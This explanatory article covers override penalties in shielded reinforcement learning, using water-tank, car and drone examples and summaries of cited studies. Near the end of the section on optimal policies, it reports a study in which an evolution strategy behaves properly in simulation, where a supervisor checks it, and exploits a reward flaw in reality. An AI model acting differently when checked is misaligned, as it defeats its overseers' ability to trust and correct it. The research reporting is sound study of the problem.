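# Penalizing blocked actions in shielded reinforcement learning

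## What does a shield do, and what reward should a blocked action get?

Shielded reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as one for a drone, car or valve, by trial and error while preventing dangerous errors. A separate module, the shield, checks each action the controller proposes and replaces it with a safe one if it is too risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems. Because the unsafe action is never carried out, it does no harm, and nothing obvious discourages the controller from proposing it again. Many designers therefore subtract a penalty from the controller's reward whenever the shield steps in. The penalty's effect depends partly on whether the learning algorithm records the proposed action, the substituted one or both.

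### Learning from reward

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank, which is simple enough to introduce the basic terms. The tank holds 100 liters. Up to one liter a second flows out, and between one and two liters a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the controller has to learn by trial and error.

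The *state*, s, is what the learner observes, here the water level and the time since the valve last moved. The *action*, a, is what the learner does, here opening or closing the valve. After each step the environment returns a *reward*, r, a number that is higher when the heater has used less energy. The learner chooses actions using a *policy*, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

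The learner wants a high *return*, meaning the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward matters, and near 1, distant rewards matter almost as much as immediate ones. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users gives the highest immediate reward, but if the battery is low, a detour to the charger can have a higher return.

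A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a) )

Here s' is the next state, b ranges over the actions available there, and α is the step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate (the reward plus the highest estimated value available from s') and the old one. The update moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one. In problems too large for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates.

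Q-learning is an *off-policy* method. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the learner takes it, so the data can come from an older policy or another controller. *On-policy* methods need data from the policy they are currently improving. The simplest, SARSA, replaces the maximum in the formula with the value of the next action the learner selects, so it learns the value of the learner's own behavior, including its exploratory actions.

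### Replacement and projection

A shield sits between the policy and the environment. When the policy proposes an action a, the shield passes it on if it is safe and otherwise executes another action a'. This replacement is an *override*, and a is then a blocked action. Control engineers call the same module a safety filter, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes it as an automatic mechanism that monitors the system's state and modifies intended actions when it detects a risk.

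A shield has to block an action before that action makes a violation unavoidable. In the tank, the valve must hold any new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and in that time up to six liters can flow in while none flows out. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, even though the tank would not overflow immediately. They built the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves a rough model allows. An action is safe if the controller can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the environment does. They also required minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when that action could lead to a violation.

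Worst-case reasoning is sometimes so strict that it leaves the learner no allowed actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) instead compute the risk of each action in each state, defined as the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. Their shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

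Shields commonly pick a' in one of two ways. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found two versions in the literature, a random draw from the safe actions and the output of a failsafe controller. Pranger and Könighofer add the least risky action available, the safe action with the highest Q-value, and a fixed action such as braking. *Action projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. If a car's policy asks for a steering angle of 14 degrees and anything up to 10 is safe, projection executes 10. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for a choice such as "open or close". Some shields use both methods. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a nearby action that it can certify as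 safe, and hands control to a fallback policy if the search fails.

A preemptive shield works differently, by giving the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, so that no proposal needs overriding.

Shields also block some harmless actions. Krasowski and colleagues require that the safety check never pass an unsafe action. The check can therefore approve only actions it can verify as safe, so it may reject safe actions that it cannot verify. The learner cannot distinguish these false alarms from justified overrides.

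### What to write down after an override

Suppose the tank holds 95 liters and the valve is closed. The policy proposes to open the valve, but the shield keeps it closed. The environment then returns a reward for keeping it closed. What should the learner record about opening it?

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with the reward it earned. For the blocked action, they let the designer choose between two rewards. The first is a punishment, a negative reward from which the learner finds out that opening is unsafe in this state without causing a spill. The second is the same reward as the executed action, which gives the learner no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, so an optimal policy may well contain them. Alshiekh and colleagues recommend keeping the shield on after training in both cases, and they state that even the punishment doesn't guarantee a final policy free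 of unsafe actions.

They also proposed a way to learn more from each override, which they tested in grid worlds. The learner submits a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks an action from outside the list. The learner then makes one update for each rejected action and one for the action executed. When the shield rejects the whole list, a ranking of one action gives two updates in a single step, and a ranking of three gives four.

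Krasowski and colleagues later sorted the possibilities into four kinds of record, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. In all four, the next state is the one the environment actually reached. The third column below shows one Q-learning update for the tank, using invented numbers: opening starts at a value of 4 and closing at 6, the executed action earns a reward of 1, the best value in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and the penalty β is 4. The last column counts how many of the 17 general-purpose replacement and projection methods in their survey used each kind. It leaves out four methods, either because they did not train with any of these records or because the information was missing.

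| Record | Action and reward stored | Effect in the tank | Methods surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | a, with the reward of a' | opening rises from 4 to 7 | 5 |
| Adaption penalty | a, with the reward of a' minus β | opening rises from 4 to 5 | 6 |
| Safe action | a', with the reward of a' | closing rises from 6 to 8 | 2 |
| Both | one penalized record for a, one safe-action record for a' | opening rises to 5, closing to 8 | 0 |

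After the naive update, the learner rates opening at 7 and closing at 6, so the next time it is at 95 liters it will prefer opening, the action the shield just blocked. The penalty of 4 keeps opening rated below closing in this example, but it also makes the learner maximize something other than the *task return*, which is the sum of the original rewards without penalties.

The four categories do not quite fit the paper that started the discussion, which Krasowski and colleagues classify as "safe action". Its punishment option is closer to "both", except that the punishment replaces the reward instead of being subtracted from it. Its shared-reward option, which gives a and a' the same reward, fits none of the four.

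Which action to store depends on the learning algorithm. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) argue that on-policy methods must store the proposed action a. These methods try to improve the policy that made the proposal, and the executed action a' did not come from that policy. Projection, for example, moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so executed actions cluster there more than the policy's own choices do. Storing a treats the shield as part of the environment, where proposing "open" at 95 liters leaves the valve closed. Off-policy methods can also store a, or they can store a' and treat the shield as an expert to learn from.

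Alshiekh and colleagues state that a shield can be treated as part of the environment only if, for a given state and proposed action, the probability of each substitute action stays constant over time. The shield and environment then form a single Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes in general also converges on this one. Replacing a blocked action with the safe action that has the highest Q-value breaks this condition while the Q-values are still changing.

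More recent advice tends to favor assigning the reward to the executed action. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) warn that overriding an action can break the link between the action and its reward, and they recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. Bista recommends the same for the critic, the component that estimates values, because otherwise it attributes outcomes to actions that weren't executed. Neither limits the advice to off-policy methods, but the objection of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues applies when the method is on-policy.

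It also leaves the learner with no information about the blocked action a if every record names a'. In a Q-table, the value of opening at 95 liters would stay at its initial 4 throughout training. If it had started at 20, the learner would keep preferring to open there, and the shield would keep blocking it. An override penalty gives the learner some information about a. Könighofer and colleagues mention elsewhere in the overview that a shield can add negative rewards to risky actions. Combining that with their main advice gives the record called "both", which no method in the survey had used.

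### Doing without the shield

A designer who adds the penalty usually hopes that the policy will *internalize* the constraint, meaning that it will rarely propose blocked actions and will stay safe without the shield. These are separate properties. The *override rate*, which papers often call the intervention rate, measures the first as the share of time steps at which the shield changes the proposed action. The *shield-off test* measures the second by running the trained policy without the shield and counting safety violations.

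A policy can do well on override rate and badly in the shield-off test, or the reverse. Suppose a policy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering an override at each step, and every blocked action would have caused a crash. Without the shield, it has about a 63 percent chance of crashing within a thousand steps. Conversely, a very cautious shield may constantly override a policy that would do no damage without it, mostly through false alarms. The shield-off test also puts the policy in states that the shield used to keep it away from, where it may have had no practice.

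One reason to want internalization even when the shield works is that running the shield can take a lot of computation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a model predictive safety filter, which solves an optimization problem at every time step to confirm that a safe path still exists some way ahead. Such filters need more computation during operation than other kinds. Some designers plan to phase out the shield before deployment, and a policy that has grown dependent on it may then perform badly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge this danger but set it aside because they assume the shield stays on.

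Shields can also be wrong. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield is only as correct as its model of the environment. If the model classifies a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the controller enter it. A policy that is itself somewhat cautious adds a second safeguard, at least where its caution does not come from the same faulty model.

Frequent overrides also make control worse, even when the shield is flawless. A policy that repeatedly pushes against a limit and gets corrected can produce a jerky, oscillating motion called chattering. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues put a safety filter on a small Crazyflie drone whose controller had trained without one, the drone followed its reference path poorly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a filter puts safety ahead of the task, so frequent or large corrections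 can take the system far from what its designer intended. The paper instead uses the safety mechanism during training to make the policy itself safer.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), however, proves that a policy trained without regard for the filter, in an environment where the filter checks every action, can reach the same performance in the limit as one trained with the constraints in mind. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation while restricting the learner as little as possible, and the same filter must stay on at deployment. Under those conditions, a designer does not need internalization to get the best return. The remaining reasons for internalization are the resources needed to run the shield, the chance of losing the shield, errors in its model and the rough control it produces.

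## Why would a learner stop proposing blocked actions?

A penalty can make a learner stop proposing blocked actions only if it changes which action the learner rates highest. Simple algebra on Q-values shows that any positive penalty is enough in principle if the learner could have chosen the shield's replacement action itself, but a small penalty may fail if the shield can do something the learner cannot. Derivations below without a named source are original, and their numbers are invented.

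### The tie and how the penalty breaks it

Suppose the learner stores the proposed action a, and the shield executes a' whenever it blocks a. The penalized reward is then

r_β(s, a) = r(s, a) if the shield accepts a

r_β(s, a) = r(s, a') − β if the shield blocks a

The next state also depends on the executed action, so a blocked proposal has the same effect on the environment as a'. If the shield picks replacements at random, Krasowski and colleagues average the rewards and transition probabilities over the possible replacements.

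Let V(s') be the return the learner expects from the next state onward, and let E stand for the average over the states that a' can lead to. If the shield always replaces a with the same a', and the learner could also have proposed a', then

Q(s, a') = r(s, a') + γ E[V(s')]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a') − β + γ E[V(s')] = Q(s, a') − β

With a step reward of −1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a next state worth 10, the blocked action and its replacement both score −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if there is no penalty. With β = 1, the blocked action scores 7 and its replacement still scores 8. Even β = 0.01 would be enough for a learner with exact values to prefer the replacement, because 7.99 is less than 8.

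When β is zero, the rewards don't favor the safe proposal, so the learner's choice depends on its initial values, chance and how the algorithm breaks ties. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about shields that withhold unsafe actions from the learner. Because the learner never receives a negative reward for those actions, they can look like safe alternatives and end up in the final policy.

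*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the tie is exact for projection. The shield maps many unsafe actions to one safe action, which the paper calls action aliasing, so they all produce the same reward and next state. With the car's steering limit of 10 degrees, proposals of 11, 14 and 30 all become 10.

The tie can reduce task return as well as safety. Many algorithms for continuous actions adjust the policy by following the slope of the estimated Q-value. Past the steering limit the slope is zero, so nothing moves a proposal of 14 degrees back toward 10, or on to 6 if that is the best angle. Markgraf and colleagues showed this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, where they trained a critic and then let a policy take 50 steps up the critic's slope. The policy reached the best action, which was also safe, when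 there was no shield, but it never reached the safe set when there was one. Projecting its final proposal onto the safe set would not have given the best safe action either. The result assumes a perfect critic, and they note that errors in a real one may ease the problem by giving the flat region some slope.

Random replacement usually produces no tie. If three safe actions are worth 8, 6 and 4 and the shield picks one at random, a blocked proposal is worth 6 on average. A learner with exact values prefers the action worth 8 even without a penalty. A tie occurs only when all the safe actions have the same value.

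A learner with a fixed penalty maximizes its task return minus β times the discounted number of overrides. Markgraf and colleagues split the Q-value accordingly, into a task part and a part for expected future penalties. The penalty can therefore also lower the value of actions that the shield accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accepted action that leads to overrides in each of the next two steps has its Q-value reduced by 0.9β + 0.81β = 1.71β, which may be enough to make the learner choose a different action.

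All of this requires the record to name the proposed action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learners whose actions a supervisor or some other mechanism changes before execution. They proved that if Q-learning updates the value of the executed action, and every action is executed infinitely often in every state, it converges to the optimal values for the unmodified environment. A shield violates the second condition because blocked actions are never executed. If the record named only the executed action, the penalty would also lower the value of the wrong action, so each blocked attempt to open the tank's valve at 95 liters would lower the value of keeping it closed. With the proposed action in the record, Q-learning takes the override into account.

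### When an override leads somewhere better

The tie holds only if the learner can choose a' itself, but some backup controllers have options the learner lacks. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, some learners chose from a short list of actions, while the failsafe controller used a continuous range, so the replacement could be an action not on the learner's list. A backup controller may also keep control for several steps and carry out a maneuver the learner has not mastered.

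Suppose the backup controller reaches a state with value 12, while the learner's best accepted action still leads to a state with value 10. The accepted action scores 8, as before. A blocked proposal scores −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8 before the penalty and 8.8 with β = 1, which is still higher. The learner prefers the accepted action only if β is above 1.8. In general, β must exceed the value of the override minus the value of the best action the shield would accept. Below that threshold, a learner with exact values will choose to trigger the shield because doing so scores higher.

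For example, a learner might be able to accelerate, coast or brake at half strength, while its backup controller can brake fully. When a quick stop is valuable, the learner can get full braking by proposing to accelerate toward the obstacle. This increases its return while the shield is running, but the car would crash if someone removed the shield. A penalty above the threshold would stop the behavior, but the car would then lose full braking. Adding full braking to the learner's list of actions avoids this conflict. Proposing to brake fully then earns the same return as proposing to accelerate, so a small penalty on blocked actions is enough to make the learner choose full braking.

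Shields can improve performance in practice too. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) observes that interference may help a controller whose performance measure is similar to the shield's, especially in unusual situations, but may hurt if their objectives differ. The shields in that paper optimize performance minus a penalty for changing the controller's output. This penalty is part of the shield's design, whereas an override penalty is part of the learner's reward.

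Another option is to give the learner no credit for rewards the backup controller earns. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method for learning with a recovery controller, sets the rewards for intermediate recovery steps to zero when training the learner. If an episode ends in failure, the method keeps the environment's reward for the last step.

Whether zeroing discourages overrides depends on the sign of the rewards. If ordinary steps earn +1, a five-step recovery loses the learner 5 before discounting, which works like a penalty, but if they earn −1, the same recovery avoids a loss of 5. In the numerical example above, zeroing the step reward would raise the override's value from 9.8 to 10.8, assuming the learner still counts the value of the state where the recovery ends. Two of the robots in *SafeExplorer* are closer to the case where zeroing works like a penalty. Rewards for the Go1, a four-legged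 robot, never fall below zero, and the simulated Ant receives a constant bonus of 1 for each healthy step, minus control and contact costs.

### Three ways to record the penalty

The simplest method is the adaption penalty from the algebra above, which subtracts β when an action is blocked and continues from the state the environment actually reached. If the learner can choose the replacement itself, proposing it is worth exactly β more than proposing the blocked action, regardless of the other rewards in the task. Adding the same constant to every reward in an endless task would not change this gap, because both values would shift equally.

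A second method treats the block as the end of the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) trains the learner on a substitute problem in which a blocked action gives a reward R, which is zero or less, and leads to an absorbing state that the learner can never leave. If the absorbing state gives no further reward, the value of the blocked action is R. The backup controller's later success no longer counts, so the learner gains nothing by triggering the shield to reach a better state. The paper also uses this construction to show that the learned policy can be safe without the shield, under conditions on the shield used in training.

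Ending the episode after a blocked action can encourage the learner to propose that action when the task has a negative value. Suppose the tank's heater uses one unit of energy every second, so each step earns −1, and the process never ends. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return is −1 / (1 − 0.95) = −20. At 95 liters, keeping the valve closed is therefore worth −20. If the learner records a blocked attempt to open the valve as the end of the episode with R = −1, that attempt is worth −1 and looks like the best action.

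The error then spreads to earlier states. A state one step from the block appears to be worth −1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −1.95, again far better than −20. The learner will fill the tank beyond 93 liters so that the shield can block it. But the episode ends only in the learner's records. The heater keeps running, and the real return is still −20.

The same thing can happen with penalties for actual failures. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on encoding safety entirely in the reward, gives an example with four states, including a goal and an unsafe state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent enters an absorbing state. If the penalty for the unsafe state is too small, the best policy enters it to avoid being stuck in another state and receiving −1 at every step. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) likewise finds that negative rewards inside the safe region can raise the penalty needed to prevent failure.

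One remedy is to make the absorbing state worse than the worst safe future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies a penalty of C at every step after the agent enters an unsafe state. It compares the resulting return with the return from staying safe forever, which is at least r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. In the tank, that bound is −20. A penalty of 1 at every step would also give a return of −20, so C would have to be larger than 1 to rule out the trap.

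Override penalties have one advantage over penalties for failure, which is that a shield can impose them as soon as the learner proposes an unsafe action. Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so in a worked example in *Safe Value Functions*, the required failure penalty grows exponentially with the time between the fatal mistake and the failure.

The table compares the first two methods, using β = 1 for subtraction and R = −1 for ending the episode. Each column heading gives the value of the best accepted action, and each entry gives the value of the blocked action, which should be lower.

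| Record | Ordinary case (accepted action: 8) | Better backup controller (accepted action: 8) | Costly task (accepted action: −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract and continue | 7 | 8.8, too high | −21 |
| End the episode | −1 | −1 | −1, too high |

The third method penalizes every action that the shield would block in the current state, whether or not the learner proposed it. Könighofer and colleagues call this an informed shield. It is especially useful when the learner can choose only from a list of safe actions, because the learner then never proposes a blocked action and would otherwise receive no penalties. It also provides more information per step. If the shield blocks six of a state's ten actions, penalizing only the proposed action covers at most one of the six on each visit, while an informed shield covers them all. In Könighofer and colleagues' tests on the game Snake, however,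 most policies trained this way were less safe when run without the shield than policies trained with no shield at all.

This method requires checking whether every action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation this takes grows in proportion to the number of actions, whereas a shield with a failsafe controller needs only one safe action. A continuous action space contains infinitely many actions, so the designer would have to check a sample.

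The designer also has to decide what value to assign to a blocked action, since it was never executed. Using only the penalty as its value treats the action as if it ended the episode, which leads to the same trap as in the costly task. Subtracting the penalty and still counting later rewards requires knowing where the replacement action would have led. The designer knows this if every blocked action in the state has the same replacement and the shield has just executed it. Otherwise, the designer needs a model of the environment.

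### Does an optimal policy ever propose a blocked action?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy would propose only safe actions, because the shield would both penalize and correct any unsafe proposal. They add that in practice the weight of the penalty affects the outcome, and a trained policy is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions.

In theory, an optimal policy never triggers an override when β is positive. If a policy sometimes does, each blocked proposal can be replaced with the action the shield would have executed. The new policy visits the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same task return, but it incurs no penalties. It therefore scores higher, so the old policy was not optimal.

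The penalty therefore does not lower the best achievable task return, provided the learner can make every substitution and several other assumptions hold. Markgraf and colleagues prove a related result for projection without penalties: the best return is the same whether the designer treats the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They also point out that a penalty changes the learner's objective. By the substitution argument, this change is harmless at the optimum under the same assumptions.

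One assumption is that the learner's values are exact. Suppose the true values are 8 for the safe action and 7 for the blocked one, but each estimate may be off by 0.6. The learner could then estimate 7.4 for the safe action and 7.6 for the blocked one, and propose the blocked one. To rule this out, β must be more than twice the largest error. Errors are likely to be worst in states the learner has rarely visited. If the water level never reached 95 liters during training, the learner has no direct experience of what happens when it tries to open the valve at that level.

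The argument also holds only if the learner can propose a safe action in every state. Alshiekh and colleagues construct their shield so that at least one safe action always remains. Könighofer and colleagues generally judge risk relative to the safest action in the state, which keeps at least one action available, though that action may itself be dangerous. If the shield would block everything the learner can propose, every proposal incurs the same penalty β, so the penalty gives the learner no reason to prefer one over another. It can still make the learner avoid the state. Suppose the best route has a task return of 10 but includes one unavoidable override, while a detour with no overrides has a return of 9.5. With β = 1 and no discounting, the penalty reduces the best route's return to 9, so the learner takes the detour and gives up 0.5 of task return.

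Forced exploration produces overrides even when the learner's values are perfect. If a learner picks a random action 10 percent of the time in states where the shield blocks half of the actions, its override rate is 5 percent. Policies that draw continuous actions from a bell curve also propose blocked actions. If the steering limit is 10 degrees and the policy draws angles with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, about 2.3 percent of its proposals exceed the limit. An on-policy learner includes the resulting penalties in its value estimates and may keep a wider margin from the limit, so the amount of exploration affects the choice of β.

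The learner must also observe everything that determines whether the shield will block an action. If it observes the tank's water level but not the time since the valve last moved, the shield will accept some proposals to open at 50 liters and block others because of the three-second rule. Suppose the shield accepts 70 percent of these proposals, and an accepted one is worth 1 more than keeping the valve closed. The average advantage of proposing to open is then 0.7 − 0.3β. With β = 1 this is 0.4, so the best policy available to the learner still proposes opening, even though the shield blocks 30 percent of these proposals. A penalty above about 2.3 would stop the proposals, but the learner would also miss the useful openings. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume in their convergence argument that the learner observes the shield's internal state, unless that state follows from what the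 learner already observes.

Finally, the decision to block must depend only on the current state and the proposed action. Langlois and Everitt tested a case where it depended on the rest of the policy. A learner could do a task in simulation or in reality, either completing it properly or exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, proper completion earned 2 and exploitation earned 3. Before allowing a real action, a supervisor checked what the policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, for a reward of −3.

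Q-learning that updated the value of the executed action ended up choosing the real task and trying to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept aborting it. An evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, evaded the supervisor by completing the task properly in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Both results held in all 100 training runs. An override penalty would not have discouraged the evolution strategy's policy, because that policy did not trigger overrides.

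## Should the penalty be fixed, or grow with the size of the correction?

A designer can subtract the same amount for every override, or an amount that grows with the distance between the proposed action a and the executed action a'. Written out, the options are

constant penalty: β

distance penalty: β · ‖a − a'‖

squared-distance penalty: β · ‖a − a'‖²

where ‖a − a'‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions. All three are zero when the shield accepts the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues describe the squared distance as a common choice. The earliest papers they credit with penalizing the distance are one by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) on predictive safety filters and one by Wang (2022) on motion planners.

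With projection, distance penalties have a clear advantage in principle because they indicate which way to change a blocked proposal, while a constant penalty only marks it as blocked.

### A limit of 1 and proposals of 1.5 and 3

Suppose an action is a single number and anything up to 1 is safe. The shield changes proposals of 1.5 and 3 to 1, so both earn the same reward as 1 (action aliasing). Without a penalty, the critic's slope is therefore zero at both proposals.

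When actions have several dimensions, the proposed actions that the shield corrects to the same safe action lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. If that safe action is at a corner of the set, they fill a wedge.

The table shows how each penalty changes the critic's ratings, assuming that executing 1 is worth 8 and β is 1. The last two columns give the slope of the rating at each unsafe proposal. A negative slope moves the proposal down, toward the limit.

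| Penalty | Value of 1 | Value of 1.5 | Value of 3 | Slope at 1.5 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Squared distance | 8 | 7.75 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The constant penalty creates a step at the limit but no slope beyond it. That is enough for a learner that compares a short list of actions, because 8 is more than 7. A learner that adjusts a continuous action has to try actions on both sides of the step to detect it. Suppose its policy draws actions from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the curve is centered at 1.5, about 16 percent of the draws are safe and score 1 higher than the rest, so the learner soon shifts the center down. If the curve is centered at 3, only about one draw in 32,000 is safe, so the learner almost never sees the higher score. A neural network may smooth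 the step into a short ramp, but that helps only near the limit.

The squared distance penalty is better at shrinking corrections than at eliminating them, because it pushes strongly against large excesses and very weakly against small ones. With a limit of 1, a proposal of 1.1 is penalized by 1 under the constant penalty, 0.1 under the distance penalty and 0.01 under the squared one. A policy that proposed 1.1 at every step would have an override rate of 100 percent but receive almost no squared penalty. The squared penalty is also more sensitive to critic errors. If an error tilts the critic's ratings upward by 0.2 per unit of action, the squared penalty balances it at 1.1, and the proposal stays there. The plain distance penalty overcomes the same error because its slope is −1 all the way to the limit.

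The size of a correction is also a poor measure of danger. On a cliff road with a steering limit of 10 degrees, steering 10.5 degrees may send the car over the edge as surely as steering 30, but the penalty for it is far smaller. The penalty also depends on the units, since a 4-degree correction gives a squared distance of 16 in degrees but about 0.005 in radians.

Under action replacement, if a backup controller always executes −1 after a block, the distance penalty jumps at the limit and keeps growing beyond it. The distance is just over 2 for a proposal barely past the limit, 2.5 for a proposal of 1.5, and 4 for a proposal of 3. If the shield instead picks a safe action at random, the penalty for the same proposal varies, and the learner has to average out the noise. Where actions have no natural distance, a constant penalty is the obvious option.

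Few studies directly compare a constant penalty with one that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues report that in a 2023 study of electricity demand by Markgraf and Althoff, agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none. They add that this was confirmed by the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who use the square of the correction's size as the penalty. Markgraf and colleagues' own experiments test only the squared penalty, so they can't show whether it works better than a constant one.

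### Shield in the environment or in the policy

The standard arrangement treats the shield as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. The policy outputs a, and the critic evaluates a. A designer can instead make the projection the last layer of the policy network, so that the policy outputs the safe action a' and the critic evaluates only safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements.

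Putting the shield in the policy looks attractive because the learner can calculate how the executed action responds to a change in the proposal. For a policy that outputs one definite action per state, the update multiplies three slopes:

(change in value per change in a') × (change in a' per change in a) × (change in a per change in the policy's parameters)

The middle factor is zero when a exceeds the limit of 1, because a' stays at 1 whether a is 1.5 or 3. This makes the whole product zero, however good the critic is. If a car's shield has capped the steering but not the throttle, the update can improve only the throttle. If the shield has capped both, the update can change neither.

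Aliasing therefore affects both arrangements, but critic errors can reduce its effect only when the shield is in the environment. When the shield is in the policy, the projection itself produces the zero gradient, and adding a penalty to the reward does not remove it.

Markgraf and colleagues tested two remedies for the policy version. One adds the squared distance directly to the loss that the policy minimizes. This pulls each unsafe proposal toward its own correction, but it ignores overrides that an action causes later, and its pull vanishes at the boundary. The other remedy, which is new in their paper, is a penalty critic. This second network rates the proposed action a by the penalties it will lead to, using the target

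β · ‖a − a'‖² + γ · (predicted penalties from the next state onward)

The policy update combines the task critic's gradient, which passes through the projection, with the penalty critic's gradient, which bypasses it. When the researchers repeated their fixed-state demonstration, the distance loss moved the policy to the boundary of the safe set, while the penalty critic moved it inside. Adding a reward penalty when the shield was part of the environment also improved convergence toward the best safe action.

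Their main experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, moving a point-like robot to a goal with at least one obstacle in the way, and running a building's battery and heat pump, which meant trading indoor comfort against electricity cost. They trained each variant seven times with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives mean test returns for TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs one action per state. Values closer to zero are better, and the columns with an added term show results for the best of the four weights.

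| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, nothing added | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without additions, the environment version did better on every task except the pendulum, as the theory suggests. Several training runs of the policy version failed to converge. The two remedies fixed most of these problems, and in a statistical test, the policy version with at least one of them always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty. The better remedy depended on the task. The distance loss was enough in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set.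 In the other tasks, the best safe action often lies inside the set, and only the penalty critic can guide the policy there.

The reward penalty had mixed effects. On the quadrotor, it reduced overrides from 194 per episode to 46 and improved the return. In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated overrides, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the TD3 policy almost never triggered the shield even without a penalty, and every penalty weight lowered its mean return. In navigation, a weight of 2 raised overrides from 84 to 97 per episode and lowered the return to −48.1. Results varied a lot between test episodes, with a standard deviation of about 20 in navigation, so the small gain there at the best weight is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

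The results were different for A2C, an on-policy algorithm whose policy draws actions at random. Its critic rates only states, not individual actions, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements of the shield then give identical updates from the same starting point. On the pendulum, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the mean return from −177 to −25 and cut overrides from 170 per episode to about 0.5. A weight of 1 raised the return only to −114. The penalty also helped on the quadrotor and slightly in the building, but it hurt in navigation at every weight.

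Adding a reward penalty left TD3's training time practically unchanged, while the policy versions took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to train because they have to differentiate the projection. The environment version is therefore the sensible baseline for a first attempt, and these results give no reason to assume that a penalty will improve it.

### Two records for one step

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the unsquared distance with a weight of 1. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts without a shield and learns one along with the policy. It needs only recorded data and a definition of failure.

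In each cycle, the method fits a model of the system's dynamics, trains a shield inside that model, and then trains the policy behind the shield while collecting new data. The shield draws a flat boundary through the space of actions, accepts those on one side, and moves any other proposed action to the nearest accepted one. The shield learns to avoid both failures and situations in which the model is uncertain. As data accumulate, the uncertain region shrinks and the shield can allow more actions.

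Each real step goes into two stores. Suppose the policy proposes 0.9, the shield changes it to 0.2, and the environment returns a reward of 5. The policy's store receives the proposed action, 0.9, and the reward minus the size of the correction, 5 − 0.7 = 4.3. The dynamics model's store receives the executed action, 0.2, and the original reward of 5.

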